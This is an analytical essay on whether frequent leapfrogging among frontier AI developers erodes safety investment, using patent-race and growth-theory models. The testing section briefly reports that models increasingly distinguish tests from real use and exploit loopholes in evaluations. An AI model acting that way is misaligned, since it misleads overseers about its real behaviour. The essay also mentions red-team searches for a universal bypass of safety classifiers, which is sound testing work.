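# Frequent Lead Changes Among Frontier AI Developers and Their Effect on Safety Investment

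## Lead changes, races and what counts as safety investment

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models keep overtaking one another. A new model leads for weeks or months before a newer one, often a competitor's, overtakes it. Before each release, the developer must decide how long to test the model, how many people and how much computing power to put on safety work, and which abilities to block or hold back. Frequent lead changes could make developers rush because a rival may release first, or they could ease the pressure to rush because a brief lead may not be worth much.

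### Frontier developers and the lead

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly meet this definition. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, added Meta in October, describing Muse Wonder as Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those three. Elon Musk's xAI fits less well, because its Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 almost nine points below the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI builds this index from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to measure model capability on a single scale. The White House treats all five companies as one group. On 29 September 2026, they and the chipmaker Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes,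 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Which developer is ahead depends on the measure. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led two rankings in the first week of November 2026, one of them by a single point over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Less than three weeks later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI and gave both the same model score. The leader can also vary by measure within a single launch announcement. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduced its September 2026 model as the world's most intelligent, but the comparison table shows it scoring 61.2 on one general index, below the 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads by 97.6 percent to 87.8 percent on a set of very hard mathematics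 problems in the same table.

A lead change happens when a new model takes first place on a stated measure. Many lead changes are between models from the same company. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took first place on 11 December 2025, and three more OpenAI models replaced it in turn in February, March and April 2026. The first company-level lead change after that came on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took first place from OpenAI. Counting by model therefore gives four lead changes in the six months after the December release, while counting by company gives one.

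Lead duration, the time spent in first place, also depends on whether one counts models or companies. Those four OpenAI models each led for four to eight weeks, close to the median of about seven weeks in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while OpenAI as a company led for almost six months. Replacing its own best model may affect how hurried a developer feels quite differently from being overtaken by a rival. In the June change, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and its predecessor 161.7, a gap much smaller than Epoch's margin of error, which spans about six points for each score.

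Leapfrogging means that a trailing developer overtakes the leader rather than only drawing level. Google did this in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's best model on the ECI, and OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later. Chinese developers have so far been catching up without leapfrogging. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Followers like these can take customers from the leader and drive down its prices without having overtaken it. A lead is steady when nobody passes the leader for a long time, however close the followers come.

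### From a trained model to general access

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how a model becomes a product. In pre-training, the model learns from large amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specifications. They then build a system around it, with an interface, links to other software, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The company may deploy the system internally for its own use or externally for customers, and it continues to monitor and update the system afterwards. These stages overlap, so developers do a good deal of testing before the model is finished.

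Two intervals matter when judging whether developers are rushing. The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release. The deployment lag is the time between a developer having a model internally and releasing it. During that lag, public rankings can be wrong about who is ahead, and rivals may not know what they are competing against. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a mathematical model of two competing firms, that a longer lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before the other can respond.

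Anthropic's release of its Mythos models shows the later steps. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, saying that wider access would have to wait for stronger safeguards. (Epoch's list of record-setting models does not include it.) A public version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June, less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass those on cyberattacks, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around these checks without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round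 of testing. Approved cyber defenders got the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

OpenAI went through the last steps much faster with GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations on launch day and promised it to paying users over the following days. The two intervals are not quite comparable, because Astra had its safeguards from the start, while Anthropic spent the spring building its own.

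Developers do not always control when their models are available. Three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it under a US government export control directive. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a standards body that would test models across the industry. By the end of September, the mood had shifted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the White House meeting with AI leaders as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

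### The four parts of safety investment

Safety investment is the time, staff, computing power and sales that a developer gives up to make its models safer. This definition is broader than a safety budget because much of what a developer gives up never appears as spending. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists slower development and lost revenue among the costs, along with testing and research.

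Outsiders can date testing more easily than other parts of safety investment, but its length is a poor guide to what the testers learned. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a month of testing in 2026 may give less assurance than a month did earlier. Automated tests, however, can do more work in less time. A shorter testing period is a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself establish that a developer tested less.

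Staff and computing power are harder to see from outside. Gan writes the computing side as a simple budget,

i + x + s = 1,

where i is the share of a developer's computing power that serves customers, x the share for research into more capable models, and s the share for safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario x is 50 percent and s is 5 percent, and these are assumptions, with no claim that any company spends this way. The budget is still useful for separating two things that people often run together. A developer can cut x and slow down without adding anything to s, if the freed chips go to paying customers. It can also raise s and keep racing, by serving fewer customers.

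The third part is safeguards that reduce sales or quality. Anthropic's filters trigger in just under 5 percent of sessions on average, and they sometimes catch harmless requests. Biologists were affected more, because at launch most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. None of this adds many days to the schedule, but a customer who keeps running into a filter may try a competitor.

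The last kind of safety investment is a decision to delay or withhold a model, such as Anthropic's choice to limit Mythos Preview. Askell and colleagues give the older example of refusing to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

These parts can move in opposite directions within a single release. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The company used stricter filters so that it could release the model sooner, increasing one kind of safety investment to limit another. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did something similar in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Whether such a trade leaves the public safer depends on how well the filters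 work, which release schedules and safety budgets don't measure.

### Why short leads might hurt safety, or help it

The pessimistic hypothesis is that when companies overtake each other quickly, every week of testing seems to risk losing ground. Askell and colleagues describe the basic mechanism, drawing on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and others. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. If all of them do, they end up in roughly the places they would have had anyway, with riskier products. The incentive to speed up persists even in a perpetual race, where companies compete to stay ahead and never finally win. It is strongest when the gap between companies is small, as it usually is when the lead changes often.

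The optimistic hypothesis is that companies have less reason to cut corners to protect a lead that will soon be gone, because it is worth less than a lasting one and a company that loses first place in March may have it back by May. Askell and colleagues agree that a race to the bottom is less likely if the advantage of being first is weak. They add that a company in second place can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction to the leader's product. Gan gets a related result from a model in which every developer publishes its findings at once. Nobody can then get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This only partly supports the optimistic hypothesis, because Gan's model rules out leads altogether, while frontier developers take turns leading for seven weeks at a time.

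Suppose first place brings v dollars of extra profit a week, and a rival will take it on a fixed date L weeks from now. Delaying a release by d weeks for more tests then costs v × d, whether L is seven weeks or fifty-two. But the same delay takes up a larger share of a shorter lead. Two weeks is 29 percent of a seven-week lead and 4 percent of a year-long one, and if d reaches L, the model never leads at all. Pessimists worry about that last case. Optimists reply that a short lead is worth little in total (v × L) and that another chance to lead will come soon. Counting lead changes is therefore not enough to decide between the two hypotheses. The answer also depends heavily on v and on whether customers won during a short lead stay after it ends.

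The little evidence on that last point is mixed. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that business leaders say their IT teams avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch as the ranking changes. Easy switching rewards speed, because whoever releases the best model next can win these customers. It also lowers the lasting value of having been first, because the customers are hard to keep.

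A separate argument holds that competition can reward safety directly. If buyers know how safe a product is and care about it, they will pay less for a dangerous one or leave its maker, and lawsuits and regulators add to the penalty. Easy switching would strengthen this effect, since customers who can change models within a quarter can also leave after an accident. Askell and colleagues think this mechanism is weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and the developer itself may misjudge the danger. An accident may reveal that a model is unsafe, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible. Many of the victims may also never have bought the product, so they cannot punish the seller by leaving. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet their safety standards have mostly held up. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation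 is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can establish which assumptions lead to which behaviour, but not which assumptions are true of OpenAI or Google. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a disaster would end the profits of both firms. The firms race if the risk is low, and unrestrained racing stops being a stable outcome if the risk is high enough. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the model does not determine which will occur. Gan's model produces numbers, but Gan assumes a research share at the start and then sets the strength of the contest to whatever level makes developers choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to come first would have to be to explain that much research, but does not measure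 the incentive itself.

Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher controls the rules and sees every choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the option labelled Unsafe more often when they were behind. This is direct evidence of how people act when they trail. However, the experiment's rules made Unsafe the faster option, and participants in this simplified race did not have to answer to customers, regulators or safety staff.

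Other industries offer evidence from real companies with money at stake, often spanning decades. But as the drug industry illustrates, their rules and liability differ so much from those for AI developers that a pattern found there may not apply to AI.

The only evidence about frontier developers themselves is the release record, which consists of dates, published test results and the companies' own explanations. This evidence is limited because a handful of companies have made only a few dozen important releases, and over the same years models grew more dangerous, testing methods changed and governments intervened. Fable 5 left the market three days after its release for a reason unrelated to any competitor, which the dates alone would not show. A shorter testing window after a rival's launch is consistent with the pessimistic hypothesis, but attributing it to the rival also requires knowing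 what the developer had planned before that launch, which companies seldom publish.

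## Patent-race models: when a firm that is behind keeps competing

A leading developer has more room to slow down if its rivals have given up than if one of them could overtake it next month. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s using patent-race models, in which firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. Much of this work is about when a firm that has fallen behind keeps competing, which depends largely on whether it can leapfrog the leader.

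### Races in which nobody is ahead

The earliest models have no leaders at all. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, let each firm buy a certain chance of success per month. If that chance is x for a given firm, the probability that it has succeeded by month t is

1 − e^(−xt),

and its probability of winning the race is x divided by the sum of all the firms' chances. A firm with a 10 percent monthly chance therefore beats a rival with a 5 percent chance two times out of three. If a year goes by without a discovery, the odds are still two to one and the expected wait for a winner is still 6.7 months, because past research counts for nothing.

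Firms in Loury's model pay for all their research at the start. When more rivals enter, each firm spends less, but total spending rises and the invention arrives sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed instead that firms pay as they go until one wins. This one change reverses the effect on each firm, which now works faster when it has more rivals. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can push research beyond the speed that is best for society.

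These models give some reason to think that rivalry speeds up research, but they have no bearing on lead changes. Vickers (1985) reviews them in a doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, and argues that they are not really models of races, because a firm's accumulated knowledge does not affect what it or any other firm does next.

### How a one-day head start can end the race

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has already spent on research. All firms work at the same fixed speed, so a late starter can never build up more experience than an early one, though it can still make the discovery first by luck. A single firm would expect a profit, but two firms that both stayed until the end would expect a loss. A firm that stops cannot come back.

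As a simplified example, suppose the prize is worth $30 million and research costs each firm $1 million a month. Nobody can make the discovery in the first 12 months of work, and after that each firm has a 10 percent chance of success per month. A firm on its own would spend $12 million in the first year and another $10 million over an average wait of ten months, for an average profit of $8 million. Two firms that start together would each win half the time, so each could expect $15 million in winnings. The average wait after the first year would fall to five months, so each firm would spend $17 million and lose $2 million on average.

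If one firm instead has a one-day head start, then after about two months it has ten months of spending left before a discovery becomes possible. From that point on, it can expect to earn $10 million ($15 million minus five months of costs) even if its rival never quits, so staying in is worthwhile whatever the rival does. The follower does not reach this point until the next day. It still expects a loss if both firms continue, and since the leader will not quit, the follower has to. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the leader has no reason to quit during the first two months and the follower has no reason to start.

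This is the most extreme form of preemption, which Fudenberg and his co-authors call ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. In the example, the follower would win 49.8 percent of the time if both firms stayed in, but it drops out because it can never become the favourite.

### Two ways for the follower to overtake

The outcome changes when progress depends partly on luck. In Fudenberg and colleagues' next model, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A less experienced firm may complete this first stage early and jump ahead.

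The prize is still $30 million and the monthly cost $1 million, but the 10 percent monthly chance of success now applies only to the final stage. In the first stage, the leader has a 7 percent chance of success per month because of its experience, and the follower has 6 percent. These first-stage chances can rise over time in the original model, but they are fixed here to keep the arithmetic simple. A firm that is alone in the final stage expects to make $20 million from that point on. If both firms reach it, each expects to make $10 million.

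Either firm quits if its rival finishes the first stage before it does. Catching up would be worth $10 million, and even a 7 percent monthly chance of that is worth only $0.7 million, less than a month of research costs. While both firms are still in the first stage, the follower has a 6 percent monthly chance of gaining $20 million. That chance is worth $1.2 million a month, more than the research costs, so the follower keeps going. In 6 cases out of 13 it finishes the stage first, and the former leader quits. The follower stays in even though it would expect to lose about $1.7 million if neither firm ever quit, a loss that was enough to drive it out of the one-stage race.

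With other parameter values, the follower may quit immediately or drop out after a certain time. Overtaking early can also be worth more than overtaking late, because a leader that has spent long enough in the first stage has so much experience that it will keep competing even after it falls behind. The follower then still has a rival during the final stage.

Delayed news of a rival's progress can have the same effect as luck. In the third model, each firm moves zero, one or two steps per period without seeing the other's current move. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

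If the follower is two steps behind, it cannot tie, so it gives up, and the leader takes a single step and keeps 9. If the follower is one step behind, a double step earns it a tie when the leader takes a single step, but it loses when the leader also takes a double step. Either firm would do worse by being predictable, so both randomise. The leader takes a double step 40 percent of the time, and the follower does so 40 percent of the time and otherwise quits. When the firms are level, both always take double steps. The leader's average spending is 1 with a two-step lead, 1.8 with a one-step lead and 3 with no lead. Doubling the prize does not change the spending of a leader that is two steps ahead, but a leader that is one step ahead then takes a double step 70 percent of the time.

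Secrecy keeps followers competing because it delays news of their rivals' progress. The shorter the delay, the smaller the gap must be for a follower to keep trying. If firms could watch each other continuously, the slightest lead would again end the race.

Secrecy about progress may also make firms less hasty about publishing what they have. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models when a firm stops improving an invention and files for the patent to preempt its rival. If the firms can see each other's progress, each files earlier to avoid losing the patent, which makes the other file earlier still, and they end up patenting less valuable inventions. If progress is secret, both wait longer. They become less willing to wait as time passes, because each expects the other to file soon, and so they settle for less valuable inventions than they would have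 accepted earlier. Deciding when to file is more like deciding when to release an AI model than deciding whether to stay in a race is, although the extra time in the model makes the invention more valuable, not safer.

### Why effort peaks when firms are close

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race in which two players take turns to move and can make as much progress as they like on each turn. Who leads depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that values the prize much more than its rival can therefore effectively lead from further back. Once one player is far enough ahead by this combined measure, the other gives up and the winner proceeds as if it had never had a rival. Competition can affect the winner only at the very start, when the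 players are close enough that whoever moves first can jump to an unbeatable position.

This all-or-nothing result depends on progress being certain. Harris and Vickers (1987) found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that when progress is uncertain, the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers' thesis analyzes a tug-of-war version, in which the first player to get a set number of steps ahead wins the prize. The table gives the effort levels for a prize of 100 when the winning margin is more than a few steps. Effort is the rate at which a player completes steps, and its cost rises with the square of that rate.

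| Gap in steps | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 30.5 | 30.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 30.5 | 15.2 | 67% |
| 2 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 89% |

The follower halves its effort as soon as it falls one step behind. The leader does not reduce its effort until it is two steps ahead, and by then the follower has nearly stopped. The follower never gives up completely, but each step it falls behind makes its next advance less likely.

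Vickers also solves a race with a finish line three stages away, which separates the effect of being close to the rival from that of being close to the end. Again with a prize of 100, a firm with one stage left works at a rate of 17.0 if its rival has three stages left, 37.8 if the rival has two left, and 66.7 if they are level. With its own distance from the end unchanged, the firm works almost four times as hard when level as when two stages ahead.

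*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race where firms can also choose how much to spend. The leader spends more than the follower, and both increase their spending if the follower catches up. A tie gives the former leader more to lose and the former follower more to win, and each firm also responds to the other's higher spending by raising its own.

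How the firms respond when one takes the lead is less certain. Being nearer to the prize encourages the leader to speed up, but a discouraged rival makes speed less necessary. In the 1985 working paper's simulations, the leader usually sped up and the follower usually slowed down. No follower worked harder after falling behind, though Grossman and Shapiro could construct a theoretical example in which one would. Followers were most likely to quit when the fixed costs of research were high, the prize was small or the firms were impatient.

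The same paper considers a leader that licenses its first-stage result to the follower. This saves the follower from repeating the work, but it also puts the firms level in the final stage, where they compete hardest. The extra rivalry can reduce their joint profits. Gan's model of frontier AI gives the opposite result because no developer in it can get ahead, whereas Grossman and Shapiro's firms still have a final prize to compete for after they share. Sharing research may therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on how much is left to win afterward.

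Laboratory tests of these predictions have had mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, effort was highest when competitors were tied and lowest among followers, as the theory predicts.

### What follows for safety

In most of these models, the leader slows down once its lead is secure. It takes single steps instead of double ones, or works at a quarter of the pace it would choose in a tie. An AI developer would need this kind of slack to test a system for an extra month without losing its place. Few leads are secure enough to provide that slack when leapfrogging is possible, which supports one part of the pessimistic hypothesis, that frequent lead changes keep even the leader under pressure.

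Frontier developers seem to meet both conditions for leapfrogging. They can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and they learn of a rival's progress late because of the deployment lag. When OpenAI retook the lead from Google within weeks in late 2025, it had probably done most of the work on its new model before Google's launch, because pre-training alone can take weeks.

The inference from research effort to safety is much weaker, because none of these models includes a choice about safety. In the models, firms choose how much research to do and cannot save time by skipping tests. A real firm that works harder might hire more people for everything, including safety. A leader that reduces its research effort saves money and computing power, but it could keep the money as profit and use the chips to serve customers instead of spending either on safety.

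Even in a market with secure leads, firms must first compete for the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues find that when two firms start level in the delayed-news model, they research intensely until one pulls ahead. On average, this burst of research uses up all the profit the winner will make. Lasting leads may therefore involve a short, intense contest and then a long quiet period, while frequent lead changes keep firms close to the intense phase. The first pattern would be worse for safety if developers made their most dangerous choices during the opening contest.

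These models offer little support for the optimistic hypothesis, but they cannot refute it either. A firm earns nothing from being ahead in a patent race until the race is over, so a lead cannot lose value by being short. Testing the hypothesis requires a model in which firms earn money while they lead.

### Where AI companies differ

Frontier AI differs from a patent race most obviously in having no single finish line. Each new model is a product to sell and a starting point for the next one, so a company that loses first place can try again within weeks. Races without an end need their own models. The finish line also accounts for some of the effort in patent races. In Vickers' three-stage race, two firms that are level work at a rate of 29.9 with three stages left, 35.9 with two left and 66.7 with one left. A contest with no end doesn't have that final acceleration. It would return if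 developers came to believe that the first company to reach some level of capability would gain a permanent advantage.

Releasing the best AI model also doesn't give a company the legal right to stop others from building a better one. In patent-race models, by contrast, a single success ends the contest for everyone, so one lucky discovery can drive out a firm that was ahead the day before.

Second place also earns money, which changes the results considerably. In the one-day head start example, suppose a firm that stays until the end and loses still makes $10 million. Two firms that both stay would then share $40 million and spend $17 million each, so each would expect a $3 million profit instead of a $2 million loss. The follower no longer has a reason to quit, so the head start no longer decides the outcome. Preemption requires a market too small for two firms, but several AI companies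 already sell competing models.

This may be why companies that trail in AI have not behaved like the laggards in these patent-race models. Chinese developers and xAI, for example, keep releasing new AI models despite being well behind the leader. Either these companies expect to overtake the leader eventually, or a position behind the leader is valuable enough to compete for.

Income for the runner-up also reduces the pressure, because effort in the tug-of-war depends on the difference between what the winner and the loser get. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 60 instead of nothing, only 40 is at stake, and the effort of two level players falls from 30.5 each to 12.2. More companies may stay in the race, but each has less reason to hurry.

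## What a temporary lead is worth when overtaking never stops

When a contest has no end, the leading company earns extra profit only until a rival releases something better. Economists have modelled such contests to explain why industries keep innovating. These models bear on the optimistic hypothesis more directly than models of patent races do, because the firms in them earn money while they lead.

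### Who makes the next advance

Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus what it would earn otherwise. Suppose a monopolist makes $60 million a year from its current product, and a new product would make $100 million a year and leave the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain $40 million a year by developing it, while a newcomer with no existing profit would gain the full $100 million. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect because the monopolist would partly be replacing its own income.

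Arrow's monopolist keeps its $60 million if it does nothing. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that could lose its position. In their model, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent, and the old product can still compete with the new one. If a newcomer got the patent, it might earn $50 million a year and the former monopolist $20 million, since competition lowers prices. The newcomer would then pay at most $50 million a year for the patent. The monopolist would earn $100 million a year with the patent and $20 million without it, so it would pay up to $80 million. It therefore preempts the newcomer by outspending it, and keeps its monopoly without needing a head start.

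Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that spending more on research raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it. A challenger gains $100 million a year by inventing the product that makes the old one worthless. The monopolist gains that much only if the challenger was about to succeed anyway, and otherwise gains $40 million. Its incentive lies between the two figures, so it does less research than the challenger. In 1985 Reinganum extended the argument to many challengers and a series of inventions. Each leader again does less research than any single challenger, so it is likely to lose its place.

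Incentives to invest therefore depend heavily on how much the new product hurts the old one. Gilbert notes that when the two are close substitutes, the incumbent can, under plausible assumptions, invest at more than twice the newcomer's rate, even when research is uncertain. Frontier AI looks more like this case, because successive models often score within a few points of each other and companies in second place still find customers. A leader then has good reason to defend its position. OpenAI replaced its own best model three times between February and April 2026, so it doesn't seem to be relying on past success.

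The leader's effort also depends on whether new firms can enter. *Innovation by Leaders* (Etro, 2004) models a leader that commits to a research budget before its rivals choose theirs. If the number of rivals is fixed, the leader chooses a small budget, because rivals respond by cutting their own and the lead lasts longer. If anyone can enter, newcomers take up any opportunity the leader leaves open, so holding back no longer prolongs the lead and the leader invests more than any other firm. Etro concludes that a lasting monopoly can be a sign of open competition, while constant leapfrogging points to barriers to entry.

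Few companies can afford to build a frontier model, so AI is closer to the case with a fixed number of rivals. By this logic, a frontier developer that visibly committed itself to slower research would slow its competitors too. But in Etro's model the rivals must observe the commitment and believe it, which is difficult because a research budget is mostly secret and easy to raise again.

### Putting a price on first place

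In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt proposed a theory of economic growth in which each innovator takes the market from the previous one and earns monopoly profits until the next innovator arrives. The leader does no research because of the replacement effect, meaning that a new innovation would replace profits it already earns. Outsiders do all the research, competing for a lead of uncertain length.

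Three numbers determine the value of such a lead, V. Let π be the yearly profit from leading, r the yearly discount rate, and λ the rate per year at which rivals overtake the leader. Anyone who owned the lead as an investment would want a yearly return of rV. They would receive π in profit, but would also face an expected loss of λV, because a rival could wipe out the whole value at any time. Setting the two sides equal gives

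rV = π − λV, and therefore V = π / (r + λ).

The average lead lasts 1/λ years. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the formula gives these values:

| Average length of lead | λ per year | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0 | 10π |
| One year | 1 | 0.91π |
| Six months | 2 | 0.48π |
| Seven weeks | 7.4 | 0.13π |

A permanent lead is worth 75 times as much as a seven-week one, so companies could behave very differently if they believed that some level of capability would settle the contest for good. Patience has almost no effect on the value of a short lead. Doubling the discount rate halves the value of a permanent lead but takes only about 1 percent off a seven-week one.

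The formula assumes that a company earns nothing after a rival overtakes it, but frontier developers often regain the lead. Suppose two companies swap places at rate λ forever, only the leader earns π, and research costs nothing. Each swap takes the advantage from the leader and gives it to the follower, so the leader's position is worth π / (r + 2λ) more than the follower's. If leads last seven weeks on average, the leader's position is worth 5.03π and the follower's 4.97π.

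Being first today is then worth 0.07π, while being in the contest at all is worth about 5π. A company that endangered its business to take the lead a little sooner would be risking far more than it could gain. This supports the optimistic hypothesis, but the example assumes that each company gets its next turn automatically. Real companies have to earn it through research, and one that fears losing its place in the contest altogether has much more than 0.07π at stake.

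The overtaking rate also depends on how hard rivals work, which depends on what they can win. In Aghion and Howitt's model, firms do less research now if they expect a lot of research to follow their own success, because that would shorten their lead. This is the original economic form of the optimistic hypothesis, but it applies to research effort and doesn't mean that short leads always go with weak incentives.

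Suppose that each successful overtaking costs challengers $100 million on average, and that they add research until a lead is worth exactly that much. If leading brings in $1 billion a year, the formula gives an average lead of 5.3 weeks. Two different changes could cut this in half:

| | Average lead | Value of a lead | Profit per week of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.3 weeks | $100 million | $19 million |
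| Leading becomes twice as profitable | 2.6 weeks | $100 million | $38 million |
| Overtaking becomes half as expensive | 2.6 weeks | $50 million | $19 million |

If leading has become more profitable, holding back a finished model costs a company twice as much per week as before. If overtaking has become cheaper, the weekly cost of waiting is unchanged, but a lead is worth less overall. Someone who saw only the dates of the lead changes could not tell which had happened, although the two cases put very different pressure on a safety team.

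### Pulling away from an equal

A company's gain from moving ahead also depends on what it earns while level with its rivals. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, model industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. When one firm is ahead, only the leader makes a profit. When the firms are level, each earns between nothing and half of a leader's profit, depending on how hard they compete on price.

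Fierce price competition makes level firms work harder, because they earn little until they pull ahead. The paper calls this the escape-competition effect. The same competition gives a follower less reason to work hard, because catching up would put it in a price war. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that perfect competition is not necessarily the best setting for innovation.

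For level firms, the model gives the effort

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h.

Here π₁ is the leader's profit, Δ is the share of that profit a level firm would gain by pulling ahead, and h is the rate at which a follower catches up through copying alone. Effort is the rate at which a firm's own research moves it forward a step. The formula leaves out discounting. The figures below use π₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

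| Profit of a level firm, as a share of the leader's | Effort of each level firm | Follower's effort | Share of time the firms are level | Steps forward in the industry per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (weak competition) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% (fierce competition) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, the industry's total progress first rises and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. Level firms work harder throughout. But they also break away from each other sooner, and the industry spends more of its time with a discouraged follower and a leader that does no research. (The leader stops because the follower would automatically copy its previous technology if it moved further ahead.)

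Aghion and colleagues looked for this pattern in 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition up to roughly the level of the typical industry, then fell. The pattern held when they used privatisations, European trade liberalisation and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. Industries whose firms were technologically close also patented more at every level of competition. When they measured innovation by research spending instead, the sample was much smaller and the curve was not statistically significant.

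The London data cover ordinary industrial research, not product safety, but the theory explains how companies can put intense effort into gaining a short lead. If companies with equally good AI models have to compete mainly on price, even a brief lead may be worth a lot. They would have less reason to pull ahead if customers saw real differences between equally capable models and were willing to pay for them. In the 2005 model, followers catch up with the leader but never leapfrog it, so the model provides evidence about close competition but little about leapfrogging.

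### Growing leads and endless leapfrogging

Whether a small lead tends to grow or disappear depends on which firm has more to gain from the next step. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) find that competition between two firms tends to move toward the state where their combined payoffs are greatest. For example, if the firms would earn 30 each when level, but 80 and 10 when one is far ahead, then a firm slightly ahead has 50 at stake in whether the gap widens or closes, while its rival has only 20. The leader therefore works harder and its lead usually grows, which economists call increasing dominance.

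Dominance can increase even without this difference in stakes. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, the firms' combined profits and research budgets are fixed, and each firm chooses only which of two lines of research to follow. A leader that is far enough ahead has more to lose from a rival catching up than it can gain by extending its lead, so it wants to choose the same line as its rival and have both succeed or fail together. The follower wants to differ and more often picks the slightly less promising line, which on average leaves it further behind. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, where the boat in front copies the other's course.

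However, Budd and colleagues found possible outcomes in which the laggard works harder than the leader even though every other influence favours the leader. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and cuts its research spending, which gives a hard-working follower time to catch up.

Giovannetti (2001), in *Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly*, shows how two firms can keep overtaking each other forever. The firms sell the same product and compete on price, so the one with lower costs sets its price at its rival's cost and takes the whole market. In each period, either firm can pay to adopt a better technology. Suppose the follower's cost is $10 per unit, the leader's is $9, and the new technology would cut either firm's cost to $8. Customers buy 90 units at a price of $10 and 100 at $9.

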